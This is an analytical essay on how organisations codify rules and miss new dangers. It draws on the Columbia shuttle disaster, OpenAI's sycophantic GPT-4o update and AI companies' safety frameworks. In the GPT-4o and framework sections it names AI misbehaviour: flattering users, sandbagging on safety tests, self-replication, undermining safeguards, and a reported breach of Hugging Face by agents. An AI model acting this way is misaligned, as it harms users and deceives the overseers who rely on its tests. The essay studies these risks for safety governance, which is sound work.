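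Osadchiy describes this process as extending a category from its typical members to marginal ones. No written rule can fully determine how it is applied, because people always rely on a background understanding of what it is for. A decision on a marginal case becomes a precedent, which makes the next such case easier to decide. After several decisions, the administrators may think of company founders as ordinary consultants, which changes the rule's meaning without changing its text.

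Schulz thought that stretching old rules reinforces them, but Osadchiy argues that it can also undermine them. Each new precedent adds a case that fits the rule's original purpose less well. Eventually the people in charge may notice that the rule no longer makes sense and rethink it, though this depends largely on whether they stop to reflect. The argument is theoretical and has no measurements behind it, but it is a plausible account of how an organisation could get out of a codification trap.

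*Ever-Changing Routines?* (Geiger and Schröder, 2014) sets out three possible responses when people openly break a rule. The organisation can deliberately keep its procedure, it can examine the rule and perhaps change it, or practice can drift without anyone deciding anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one dangerous form of drift the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety norm.

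### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

Stanford's administrators could often learn by repetition, since students enrol and professors need offices every year. An organisation that wants to prevent disasters has far less experience to learn from. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, suggests studying the few events that occur in much more detail and having several groups each interpret them. Organisations can also learn from near misses, or from simulations of events that have never happened.

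A near miss is hard to learn from because it supports opposite conclusions. When two aircraft almost collide, the event shows that a collision could happen, but also that the pilots managed to avoid one. March, Sproull and Tamuz therefore distinguished reliable learning, in which people come to share an interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation is correct. A safety committee can agree on an interpretation that is wrong.

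A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company has released ten models without a serious accident. If each release carried the same independent risk r, the chance of ten safe releases would be (1 − r)¹⁰, which is 5% when r is about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the company can rule out only accident rates above roughly one in four. It needs other evidence to show that the risk is small. Capability evaluations provide some by simulating an attack that hasn't happened, but their results can be as ambiguous as a near miss. If a model falls just short of a threshold, readers may disagree about whether the result is a warning or proof that the system works.

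### The case for having rules anyway

Without written rules, people would have to solve the same problems repeatedly, and they might do it worse. Zhu and Schulz (2019), in *The Dynamics of Embedded Rules*, studied rules in healthcare, including instructions for inserting and removing a chest tube. Such a rule records what others have learned, sometimes through serious mistakes. A nurse who doesn't have to work out the procedure can focus more on the patient's unusual symptoms. Hospitals can also update their rules as knowledge improves.

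Research on innovation gives this view some support. Osadchiy notes that studies taken together show no significant negative effect of formal rules on innovation. Ricard, describing work by the sociologist Paul Adler, writes that some organisations use standard procedures to coerce their staff, while others, such as Toyota, use them to help staff do their work. Such organisations can also have procedures for changing procedures, an idea Geiger and Schröder trace to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. A simple example is a scheduled review of whether each rule still serves its purpose.

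Surprises are still a worry, however. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied complex organisations, argued that those with many rules do worse when their surroundings change. In Ricard's summary, separate departments design their rules in isolation, and nobody sees how the rules interact until a sudden change strains the whole system. An organisation could therefore be good at inventing products but slow to recognise a danger that falls between two departments.

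Rules don't have to accumulate. In *Weber and legal rule evolution*, Jennings and colleagues (2005) followed a regional water law over 90 years and found that it became shorter, with long periods of gradual expansion followed by rapid collapse. Most of the expansion came from revisions to existing sections, so counting only new sections would have missed it. Ricard points out that lawmakers had moved some of the content into other laws. A shorter document doesn't necessarily mean fewer or simpler obligations.

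Schulz favoured getting rid of rules more often. According to *The Second Law of Bureaucracy*, Larsen's summary of the 1998 paper for general readers, Schulz suggested automatic expiry dates, so that a rule would lapse unless somebody renewed it. If safety rules worked this way, a company under commercial pressure could weaken its protections by doing nothing. A fixed review date, with the old rule in force until the company adopts another, would avoid that problem while still requiring someone to reconsider the rule.

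### Predictions for AI frameworks

If existing rules absorb new problems, a developer that finds an unlisted danger will first try to handle it under a category its framework already has. It will add a separate category late, perhaps only when it rewrites the whole document. One can check this by comparing when evidence of a danger appeared with when the framework first included a threshold for it. A developer that promptly added categories while keeping its old ones would be a counterexample.

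The findings on attention suggest that companies will revise their frameworks more often after outside events, such as a new law or a public accident, than after their own test results, and that they will change several connected parts at once. Publication dates make the timing fairly easy to check, though a company may have planned a revision long before the event that seems to have caused it.

Schulz's work on neglected rules suggests that when thresholds have gone a long time without adjustment, companies are more likely to drop them or replace them in an overhaul than to make small corrections. If developers instead adjust each threshold regularly as the tests improve, the Stanford pattern doesn't apply to them.

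If a company stretches the meaning of a threshold, the change should appear in its decisions before it appears in the text. Its approval body would settle a hard case by reinterpreting the wording, then rely on that interpretation for the next model. Readers can look for this by comparing successive published assessments of the same threshold. A new interpretation isn't necessarily bad, since the original wording may have been poor, but it would show that the company had changed its rule without saying so.

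If rules instead free people's attention, companies with detailed frameworks should notice unlisted dangers sooner than companies with brief ones, because routine testing covers the familiar dangers. This is harder to check because the companies with the most detailed frameworks also tend to have more safety staff and more capable models.

Stanford is an imperfect guide to AI frameworks. The study found tendencies across many rules over almost a century, whereas an AI framework has a handful of thresholds and a few years of history. A single case can illustrate one of these mechanisms but can't establish how common it is. The incentives also differ, because university administrators mostly write rules for other people, while a framework restricts the company that writes it, at times when obeying it could be expensive.

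The evidence from the bank and the manufacturer suggests that companies also neglect rules for long periods, but they had more time to revise them than AI developers do. The bank changed a typical rule about once every three years. The length of task that AI models can complete would double about twelve times in that period at METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days. A delay that inconvenienced the bank could leave an AI developer with a threshold written for much weaker systems.

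March and colleagues also studied only written rules, and Vakkuri notes that unwritten ones often matter more in practice. AI companies publish their frameworks but not all of their internal procedures. Staff may have started testing for a new danger months before the published document mentions it, or may have stopped following a passage the document still contains.

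## Warnings discounted by procedure in the Columbia shuttle and a ChatGPT update

The Stanford researchers counted rules, so they could not see when one person noticed a new problem and another decided that an old category covered it. Accident investigators sometimes can, because they get the emails, log entries and meeting transcripts. One of the fullest such records concerns the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. In a far less serious case, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts, withdrew it within days and then described how it had decided to release it.

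### How foam strikes became routine

The shuttle flew into space attached to a large fuel tank covered in insulating foam. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam came off near the bipod struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. In a case study for its staff, NASA (2013) says the piece was about two feet long and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. The foam broke through the heat protection on the wing's front edge. In a summary published by Spaceflight Now, the official investigators named this breach as the physical cause of the accident.

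NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the crew. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how the agency came to accept such shedding. On the first shuttle flight, in 1981, debris damage forced workers to replace more than 300 heat tiles. Engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known this would happen. But the shuttle landed safely, and foam kept falling off the tank on later flights. Photographs show it on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images.

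Under NASA's procedures, staff classed an event as "out-of-family" if it was outside the expected range or had never happened before, and as "in-family" if NASA had already seen, analysed and understood it. If managers declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", someone had to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch.

Managers could close an anomaly without finding its cause. After the first known loss of foam from the bipod area, in 1983, they closed the anomaly because workers had repaired the shuttle. In 1992 another piece of foam caused the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office closed that anomaly as an "accepted risk", while another decided that it wasn't a safety issue. After two flights in 1993, managers closed foam anomalies partly because such debris was "in-family". Foam loss was familiar by then, but engineers still didn't understand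 why it happened.

In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of bipod foam that dented one of its booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew of. Managers instead assigned an "action" to find the cause, and its deadline slipped past Columbia's scheduled return. The rules didn't require anyone to discuss an action at Columbia's pre-launch review, and nothing in the review documents suggests that anyone did.

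The argument for flying in the meantime was that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which foam was known to have come off the bipod. Those three flights are very little evidence. By the same calculation as for a company's run of safe releases, they rule out only a chance of disaster above 63% per loss, at the 95% confidence level. Even 112 safe flights are compatible with foam destroying one shuttle in every 38 flights.

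NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same place again. The office left out three known losses and included the right-hand side of the bipod, where nobody had ever seen foam come off. The board counted seven losses in the 72 flights with images good enough to check, or about one in ten.

### A damage model outside its range

Photo analysts spotted the strike on film the day after launch. NASA's main shuttle contractor classed it as out-of-family, and engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team to study it, so the procedure for surprises worked at first. The team estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deeply debris would penetrate a heat tile:

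p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × ρₜ^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density, and V is its speed perpendicular to the tile's surface. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρₜ are the tile's strength and density. Doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth if the debris keeps the same shape and everything else stays the same. The formula can be used to predict the depth for debris of any size, but engineers had checked it only on small pieces.

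| | Range in which engineers had validated Crater | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam was about 400 times larger than the largest test piece. Nobody had tested anything bigger because engineers didn't believe bigger debris could hit the shuttle.

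Crater predicted that the foam would go through the full thickness of the tile and expose the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result because Crater had overpredicted damage in the tests on small pieces, and because its formula didn't include a stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were reasonable, but nobody had checked whether they held for a piece this large. The analyst who ran the model had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but didn't consult Boeing's more experienced specialists.

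The wing's front edge had carbon panels instead of tiles. The team assessed these with a similar formula, which engineers had calibrated in 1984 with pieces of ice less than an inch across. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In the one scenario where the foam hit the panels, the angle was 21 degrees, but the engineers judged that the foam wouldn't break through, since it was lighter than ice. They did no further analysis of the panels, where the fatal damage had occurred.

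In both calculations, the engineers discounted an alarming result based on experience with much smaller impacts. Evaluators of an AI model could make the same mistake by interpreting its test scores based on experience with much weaker models.

### Three requests for a picture

The engineers knew that their analysis was uncertain and wanted pictures of the wing, which the military could take from the ground or from space. The photo analysts asked for them first, on the second day of the flight. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager asked a NASA manager for them. That same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his department that without better images the team's answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible".

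By the next morning, two NASA managers had contacted the military. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, heard about this and asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said no, and NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham hadn't asked the Debris Assessment Team. Rocha had sent the team's request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, which made it look less urgent to the managers.

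A contractor's manager told the team that NASA would ask for pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked the engineers what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that the damage was bad to get them. The engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although normally anyone who wanted to fly one had to show that it was safe.

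Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible". He didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

NASA was much less strict about how its managers should deal with a possible emergency than about who could ask for information. The Mission Management Team was supposed to meet every day but met on only five days of the 16-day flight. Under standing procedures, the Debris Assessment Team should have become a "Tiger Team", with a defined role and a manager responsible for it, but nobody gave it that status. Yet after the cancellation, a NASA official wrote to the military to insist that future requests come through "official channels".

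On 24 January the engineers presented their results to a crowded room. They stressed the uncertainties, but said that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. A manager then summarised this for the Mission Management Team without the engineers' charts, and nobody asked a technical question. The official minutes don't mention the strike. The managers took a limited analysis that had failed to find a danger as evidence that there was none.

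The engineers had not predicted a disaster. When a manager asked several of them on 27 January whether they agreed that the flight was safe, they all said yes, although most still wanted the pictures. The pictures were worth taking even if the engineers weren't sure of the danger, because the drawbacks were small. Ham worried that manoeuvring the shuttle would interrupt scientific experiments. She also said that nothing could be done about any damage, but the board later described a rescue or repair that might have saved the crew.

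In the summary published by Spaceflight Now, the investigators wrote that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

### Failures of foresight and the normalization of deviance

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official accident inquiries for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) and saw "failures of foresight" as a common feature of large disasters. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), Turner argued that people miss early warnings because of shared beliefs about which hazards matter and how to avoid them. He called the time before a disaster the "incubation period", when events that contradict those beliefs accumulate but nobody connects them.

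Turner also noticed that a well-defined hazard can draw attention away from a vaguer one. This happened to the Debris Assessment Team. It concentrated on the tiles, for which it had a formula and past cases to compare, and made only a rough estimate for the carbon panels.

Diane Vaughan developed her idea of the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before the disaster, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching, and managers overruled them.

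Vaughan argued that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, and rejected the explanation that they had weighed the danger against the schedule and gambled. They had redefined the damage as normal in small steps, each of which seemed reasonable given the last. People can therefore follow procedures in good faith and still approve something that their original rules would have forbidden. Levitt and March's competency traps also begin with good results, but they concern skill with an old method rather than tolerance of a known fault.

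The board aptly applied Vaughan's term to the foam losses. NASA had a clear rule, broke it repeatedly, formally accepted each violation, and then cited the earlier acceptances as grounds for flying again. Turner's theory explains NASA's failure to notice two of the bipod losses, in 1992 and 1994, until investigators asked it to review old images.

These failures call for different remedies. To find warnings that nobody has noticed, an organisation needs better monitoring and someone to combine the reports. If people have seen the warnings and already agreed to accept them, more monitoring does little good, and someone who wasn't involved in the original decision needs to reopen it. The board found that NASA had a process for revising a hazard analysis when a design changed, but not when something unexpected happened.

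### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that this could be a safety problem, especially for users' mental health.

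One likely cause was that OpenAI had started rewarding the model partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

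| Check before launch | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no failures |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the update |
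| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked to it | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its researchers were studying related problems. The expert testers hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good scores against the testers' vague concerns. It released the update because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

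The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it used the same kind of ratings to evaluate the model in the trial. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on such a test. The expert testers were one of the few checks that didn't depend on whether users were pleased, so their doubts deserved more weight than a simple count of good and bad results would give them.

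By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was fully available for about three days before OpenAI started to withdraw it.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. It promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination (making things up) and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early.

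The stakes were far higher for Columbia. Seven people died, and nobody could undo the damage once the shuttle had begun its descent. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, and its account doesn't report any deaths or injuries. Columbia is also much better documented. Independent investigators published the emails and transcripts, whereas OpenAI gave its own account a week after releasing the update, without saying how many testers had doubts or what scores the model had received.

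The GPT-4o case also concerns a behaviour rather than a capability. The update made the model more flattering, which a threshold for dangerous capabilities could not have caught. The case shows how OpenAI handled doubts in its ordinary launch process, but not that its Preparedness Framework failed.

The ChatGPT case looks more like Turner's failure of foresight, in which people had pieces of the warning but didn't put them together, than a clear example of the normalization of deviance. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and the company doesn't describe a series of earlier launches at which it knowingly accepted more and more of it. An important similarity to Columbia is that the people with doubts had to produce evidence that the official tests weren't designed to provide.

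### Are AI companies drifting towards disaster?

Barkett and colleagues draw on Vaughan's work on Challenger and two other cases to argue that AI companies have the same weaknesses as organisations that suffered major disasters. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979, had got used to handling small faults with informal workarounds. Boeing engineers gradually gave the 737 MAX's flight-control software more power to push the plane's nose down and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

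They identify four mechanisms. Pressure to produce makes safety work seem like an obstacle, and past success makes people overconfident. The division of labour keeps warnings from reaching the people who could act on them. Finally, outside oversight loses its independence, as when Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for their own company's planes.

Barkett and colleagues see all four in AI development. Companies compete to release models, take good test scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and separate their safety teams from their product teams. They also write and enforce their own safety frameworks. The paper cites the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that the danger is no longer hypothetical. It concludes that a company could complete every step of its safety process and still drift towards disaster.

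All three historical cases ended in disaster, so they can't show on their own how much these four weaknesses affect the risk of one. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 organisations have the weaknesses and 100 don't, and that 1% of each group suffers a disaster. There will be nine disasters in the first group and one in the second. A researcher who investigates only the disasters will find the weaknesses in nine cases out of ten, even though they made no difference to the risk. To measure their effect, one would also have to study organisations that had the same weaknesses and no disaster.

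Barkett and colleagues partly accept this. They chose the cases for their unusually complete records, and say the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. That is a fair defence of the case studies, but it doesn't support the paper's stronger claim that AI companies may be "structurally predisposed to drift toward failure", because that claim is about how likely failure is.

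The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. This is some evidence that the pattern is widespread, but the review was about how researchers had applied the concept, so it probably included few organisations where nobody had looked for it. If such drift is common and disasters are rare, most drifting organisations must either correct themselves or avoid disaster by luck, and the review doesn't show which.

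The evidence about AI companies is even weaker. The paper relies mostly on general writing about AI races to show that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, and it cites no records of particular launch decisions. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is better evidence on this point, though it covers only one decision.

Barkett and colleagues admit that the departures of safety researchers and the revisions to company frameworks could also mean that companies are learning under difficult conditions. They suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety information, which would indicate learning, or follow competitors' moves and use more permissive wording, which would indicate slipping standards. This test is useful, but a rival's new model can provide safety information and competitive pressure at the same time, so the timing of a revision won't always show which explanation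 is right.

### Strict procedures that leave room for doubt

In the 1980s another group of researchers, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. They called these high-reliability organisations because they did dangerous work every day with very few serious accidents. All of them had detailed procedures and trained their staff to follow them closely. Their safety records suggest that people can follow strict rules and still notice something new.

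Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described what high-reliability organizations do differently in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Staff at these organizations treat a small fault as a possible symptom of a larger one, even if nothing bad has happened yet. They are reluctant to put an odd event into a familiar category, and they pay close attention to what people doing the work are seeing. They also practise recovering from errors. In an emergency, decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank.

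Flight operations on an aircraft carrier show how this can work alongside a strict hierarchy. The crew follow fixed routines, but even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing. Weick and Sutcliffe describe a seaman who reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Officers sent airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched for it. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him, although he had caused the disruption by losing the tool.

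NASA's engineers on Columbia had to establish a "mandatory need" before anyone would get them more information, and the managers who could have helped had no rule telling them to investigate an unresolved doubt. A high-reliability organisation would have given the engineers a recognised way to ask for pictures and required a manager to answer their argument. This would have added a procedure rather than given people more freedom to ignore the existing ones.

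NASA had responded better in December 1988, less than three years after Challenger, when debris hit Atlantis during its launch. Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the next day with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia didn't carry an arm on its last flight, so an inspection would have been harder, but managers also declined the military's help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took the contrast as evidence that NASA had lost its institutional memory. The comparison is useful because the agency was the same and the warnings were similar, though two flights aren't enough to establish why the responses differed.

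High-reliability research has its own selection problem, since the researchers chose organisations with good records, and some of these may have been lucky. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan found that the American nuclear arsenal had a series of dangerous near misses despite its apparently excellent record. Studies of successful organisations show that strict procedures and attention to anomalies can go together, but they don't prove that the habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe caused the success.

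These organisations also have advantages that AI developers lack. Carrier crews land aircraft thousands of times and find out within seconds whether each landing went well. They know what a safe landing looks like, so they can recognise an unusual one. An AI company releases far fewer models than a carrier lands aircraft, each model has somewhat different abilities, and the company may not discover a problem for months. Navies and air traffic controllers also don't have to worry about a competitor taking their customers while they investigate.

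AI developers could still copy the way these organisations handle doubts. A company could let any expert tester pause a launch for a few days. In that time, someone outside the product team would have to investigate the concern and reply in writing. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar, with written answers to safety objections and a route for appeals outside the management chain that ships the product.

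Most such pauses would probably turn out to be unnecessary. If a company made 20 updates a year and testers objected to a fifth of them, three-day pauses would add up to 12 days of delay. That seems acceptable for changes to a chatbot's personality, when the old version still works. Pausing the release of a major new model would do more harm to the company, but a mistake might do more harm too. OpenAI's revised process is an improvement because it lets a qualitative concern block a launch. However, OpenAI doesn't say in its account how strong the concern must be, or who decides when the testers and the scores disagree.

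## How a risk gets onto the list

A tester's doubts about a model can delay its launch, but they won't affect how the company handles its next model unless somebody turns them into a rule. In a safety framework, this means adding the danger to the list of capabilities the company tests for. Most frameworks contain detailed rules for the dangers already on the list and very little on how to find new ones.

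### Scores for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has measured this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it didn't mention the practice, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 50% if it had a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% only if its approach was exemplary. Noncommittal wording such as "may consider" lowered the score.

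The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best passage any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could improve a great deal by copying. Copying wouldn't help them much on the criterion for unknown risks, however, because nine companies scored 0% and the best score was Amazon's 10%.

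To score well, a company had to commit to a process for finding unknown risks before it releases a model. These could be new kinds of danger or new routes to familiar ones. The company also had to explain why the people searching had enough expertise, time and access to the model. An internal search counted for 70% of the score and a search by outsiders for 30%. Amazon got 10% for describing its red teamers, the people who probe a model for faults, as "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Nvidia and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, got 7% for similar hints.

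Stelling and colleagues scored searches after release separately, and there the results were slightly better:

| Company | Search for unknown risks before release | Search for new risks after release | Way of adding new risks to its assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 7% | 10% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI | 0% | 10% | 10% |
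| xAI | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Meta made the clearest promise. Its framework provides for regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops with experts, allows for "entirely new risk domains", and commits the company to designing new tests for the threats it identifies. But Meta set no timetable, and the process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that could do most of an unlisted attack wouldn't trigger it. Cohere matched Meta's score for spotting new risks, mostly because it monitors continuously for security flaws, but it had no way of adding what it found to its assessments.

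Meta had a way to add risks to its list, but the list was still short. The framework that SaferAI scored did not cover loss of control, in which people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

These scores measure written promises. Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but got no credit for it, because its framework didn't commit the company to continuing. A score of 0% therefore means that a company made no public commitment to search, though its staff may be searching anyway. The scores also don't show whether a promised process is any good or whether the company will follow it. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests.

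SaferAI isn't a neutral party either. Three of the researchers helped write the proposal that they took the criteria from, and the organisation helped G42 with its framework, which came third overall. They disclose the G42 connection and publish their reasons for each score, so readers can check the results. The finding on unknown risks is one of the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on whether a commitment exists. However, it predates February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored.

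The overall scores are a poor guide to how well a company would notice something new. The search before release makes up a fifth of one of four equally weighted groups of criteria, or 5% of the total, so a company that skipped it could still score 95%.

In its 2023 trial framework, OpenAI set up a "dedicated workstream for identifying and adding new or nascent categories of risk" and conceded that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues note that the company dropped the workstream from the April 2025 version, which has rules for deciding whether a danger belongs on the list.

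### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI calls the capabilities on its main list Tracked Categories. A capability qualifies if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a danger that could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm | One whose route to harm nobody has worked out |
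| Measurable | Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for harm | One that only people with secret information can study |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A wave of fraud costing a few billion dollars |
| Net new | Nobody could do it in that form, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of 2021 | A crime that AI makes no easier or cheaper |
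| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can remedy it | A slow harm that society can notice and correct |

A short list is easier to manage well because each category needs its own account of how the harm could happen, its own tests and its own safeguards. A company that tracked fifty dangers would probably track most of them badly. OpenAI says it set strict criteria for listing a risk so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

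Unlike the rest, the first two criteria depend on what researchers know as well as on how dangerous the capability is. A new danger is likely to fail both, because nobody has had time to work out how it would cause harm or to build a test for it. It may still be just as deadly as one that meets them.

OpenAI's answer is a second list, called Research Categories, with five entries: acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming on safety tests (sandbagging), surviving and replicating without human help, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. The company promises to study how harm could occur in these areas, develop better tests, and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings and can recommend changes to the framework.

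The Research Categories have no thresholds, but they can affect how OpenAI handles a tracked danger. For example, if a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI may require evidence that its protections would still work. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI can assume that its real ability is at the top of the plausible range. But OpenAI has no deadline for deciding whether a Research Category should become a tracked one, so a danger could remain a Research Category for years.

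OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the first list to the second in April 2025. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the danger by itself, and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. Only the physical barriers are a good reason for less concern, because the secrecy affects OpenAI's ability to measure the danger, not the danger itself. Still, a threshold is of little use without a test to show when a model has reached it.

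### Persuasion and manipulation

OpenAI's 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, the ability to change what people believe or do. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, arguing that it didn't fit the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems it causes need society-wide solutions, such as ways to show where a piece of content came from. OpenAI still prohibits using its products for political campaigning and investigates covert influence operations, but under other policies.

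OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Severity and immediacy seem most likely. If a propaganda campaign changed the result of an election, the damage could be enormous, but it would build up gradually and be hard to measure in deaths or attribute to one model.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite by adding a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study, only Google DeepMind's covered all four main areas the researchers looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research.

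The two companies build similar models and can read the same research. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. This is evidence that models can persuade, but it doesn't establish how much damage that ability could do or whether a test before release is the right way to prevent it. The companies seem to disagree mainly on those two questions, which a better test of persuasiveness wouldn't resolve.

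OpenAI gave reasons for leaving dangers out. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 scored above 10% for doing so, and Anthropic's score was low partly because it didn't justify giving cyberattacks less priority. Cohere explicitly excluded nuclear weapons and self-replicating models, saying the research was immature and often didn't make clear how harm would occur. Stelling and colleagues point out that Cohere didn't say what evidence would change its mind.

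Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. Admission rules like OpenAI's and Cohere's favour waiting. Developers often add safeguards against a tracked danger while they are still unsure, but an unlisted danger has to become fairly well understood before they treat it with the same caution.

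### Ways to find an unlisted danger

Ordinary red teaming checks for known faults, such as whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, people explore a model without a fixed set of dangers in mind, which can reveal things nobody would have thought to test for. While testing GPT-4o's voice mode in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice. The company described this as rare in its published account of the model, and added a check to block unauthorised voices.

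The number of conversations limits what testers can find. Suppose 100 testers each have 100 conversations with a model, and a dangerous behaviour appears once in every 100,000 conversations. The chance that any of them sees it is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. If the public has ten million conversations with the model on its first day, the behaviour will appear about 100 times. Skilled testers can improve these odds by looking in likely places, but they then rely on their own idea of what might go wrong. Someone also has to recognise the behaviour, which the expert testers of the sycophantic GPT-4o update failed to do.

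Monitoring after release covers far more conversations than testing before release. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. This is useful, but cyberattacks were already on most companies' lists, and the people who ran the monitoring knew what to look for. A danger that nobody has identified may leave plenty of traces in the logs without triggering an alarm.

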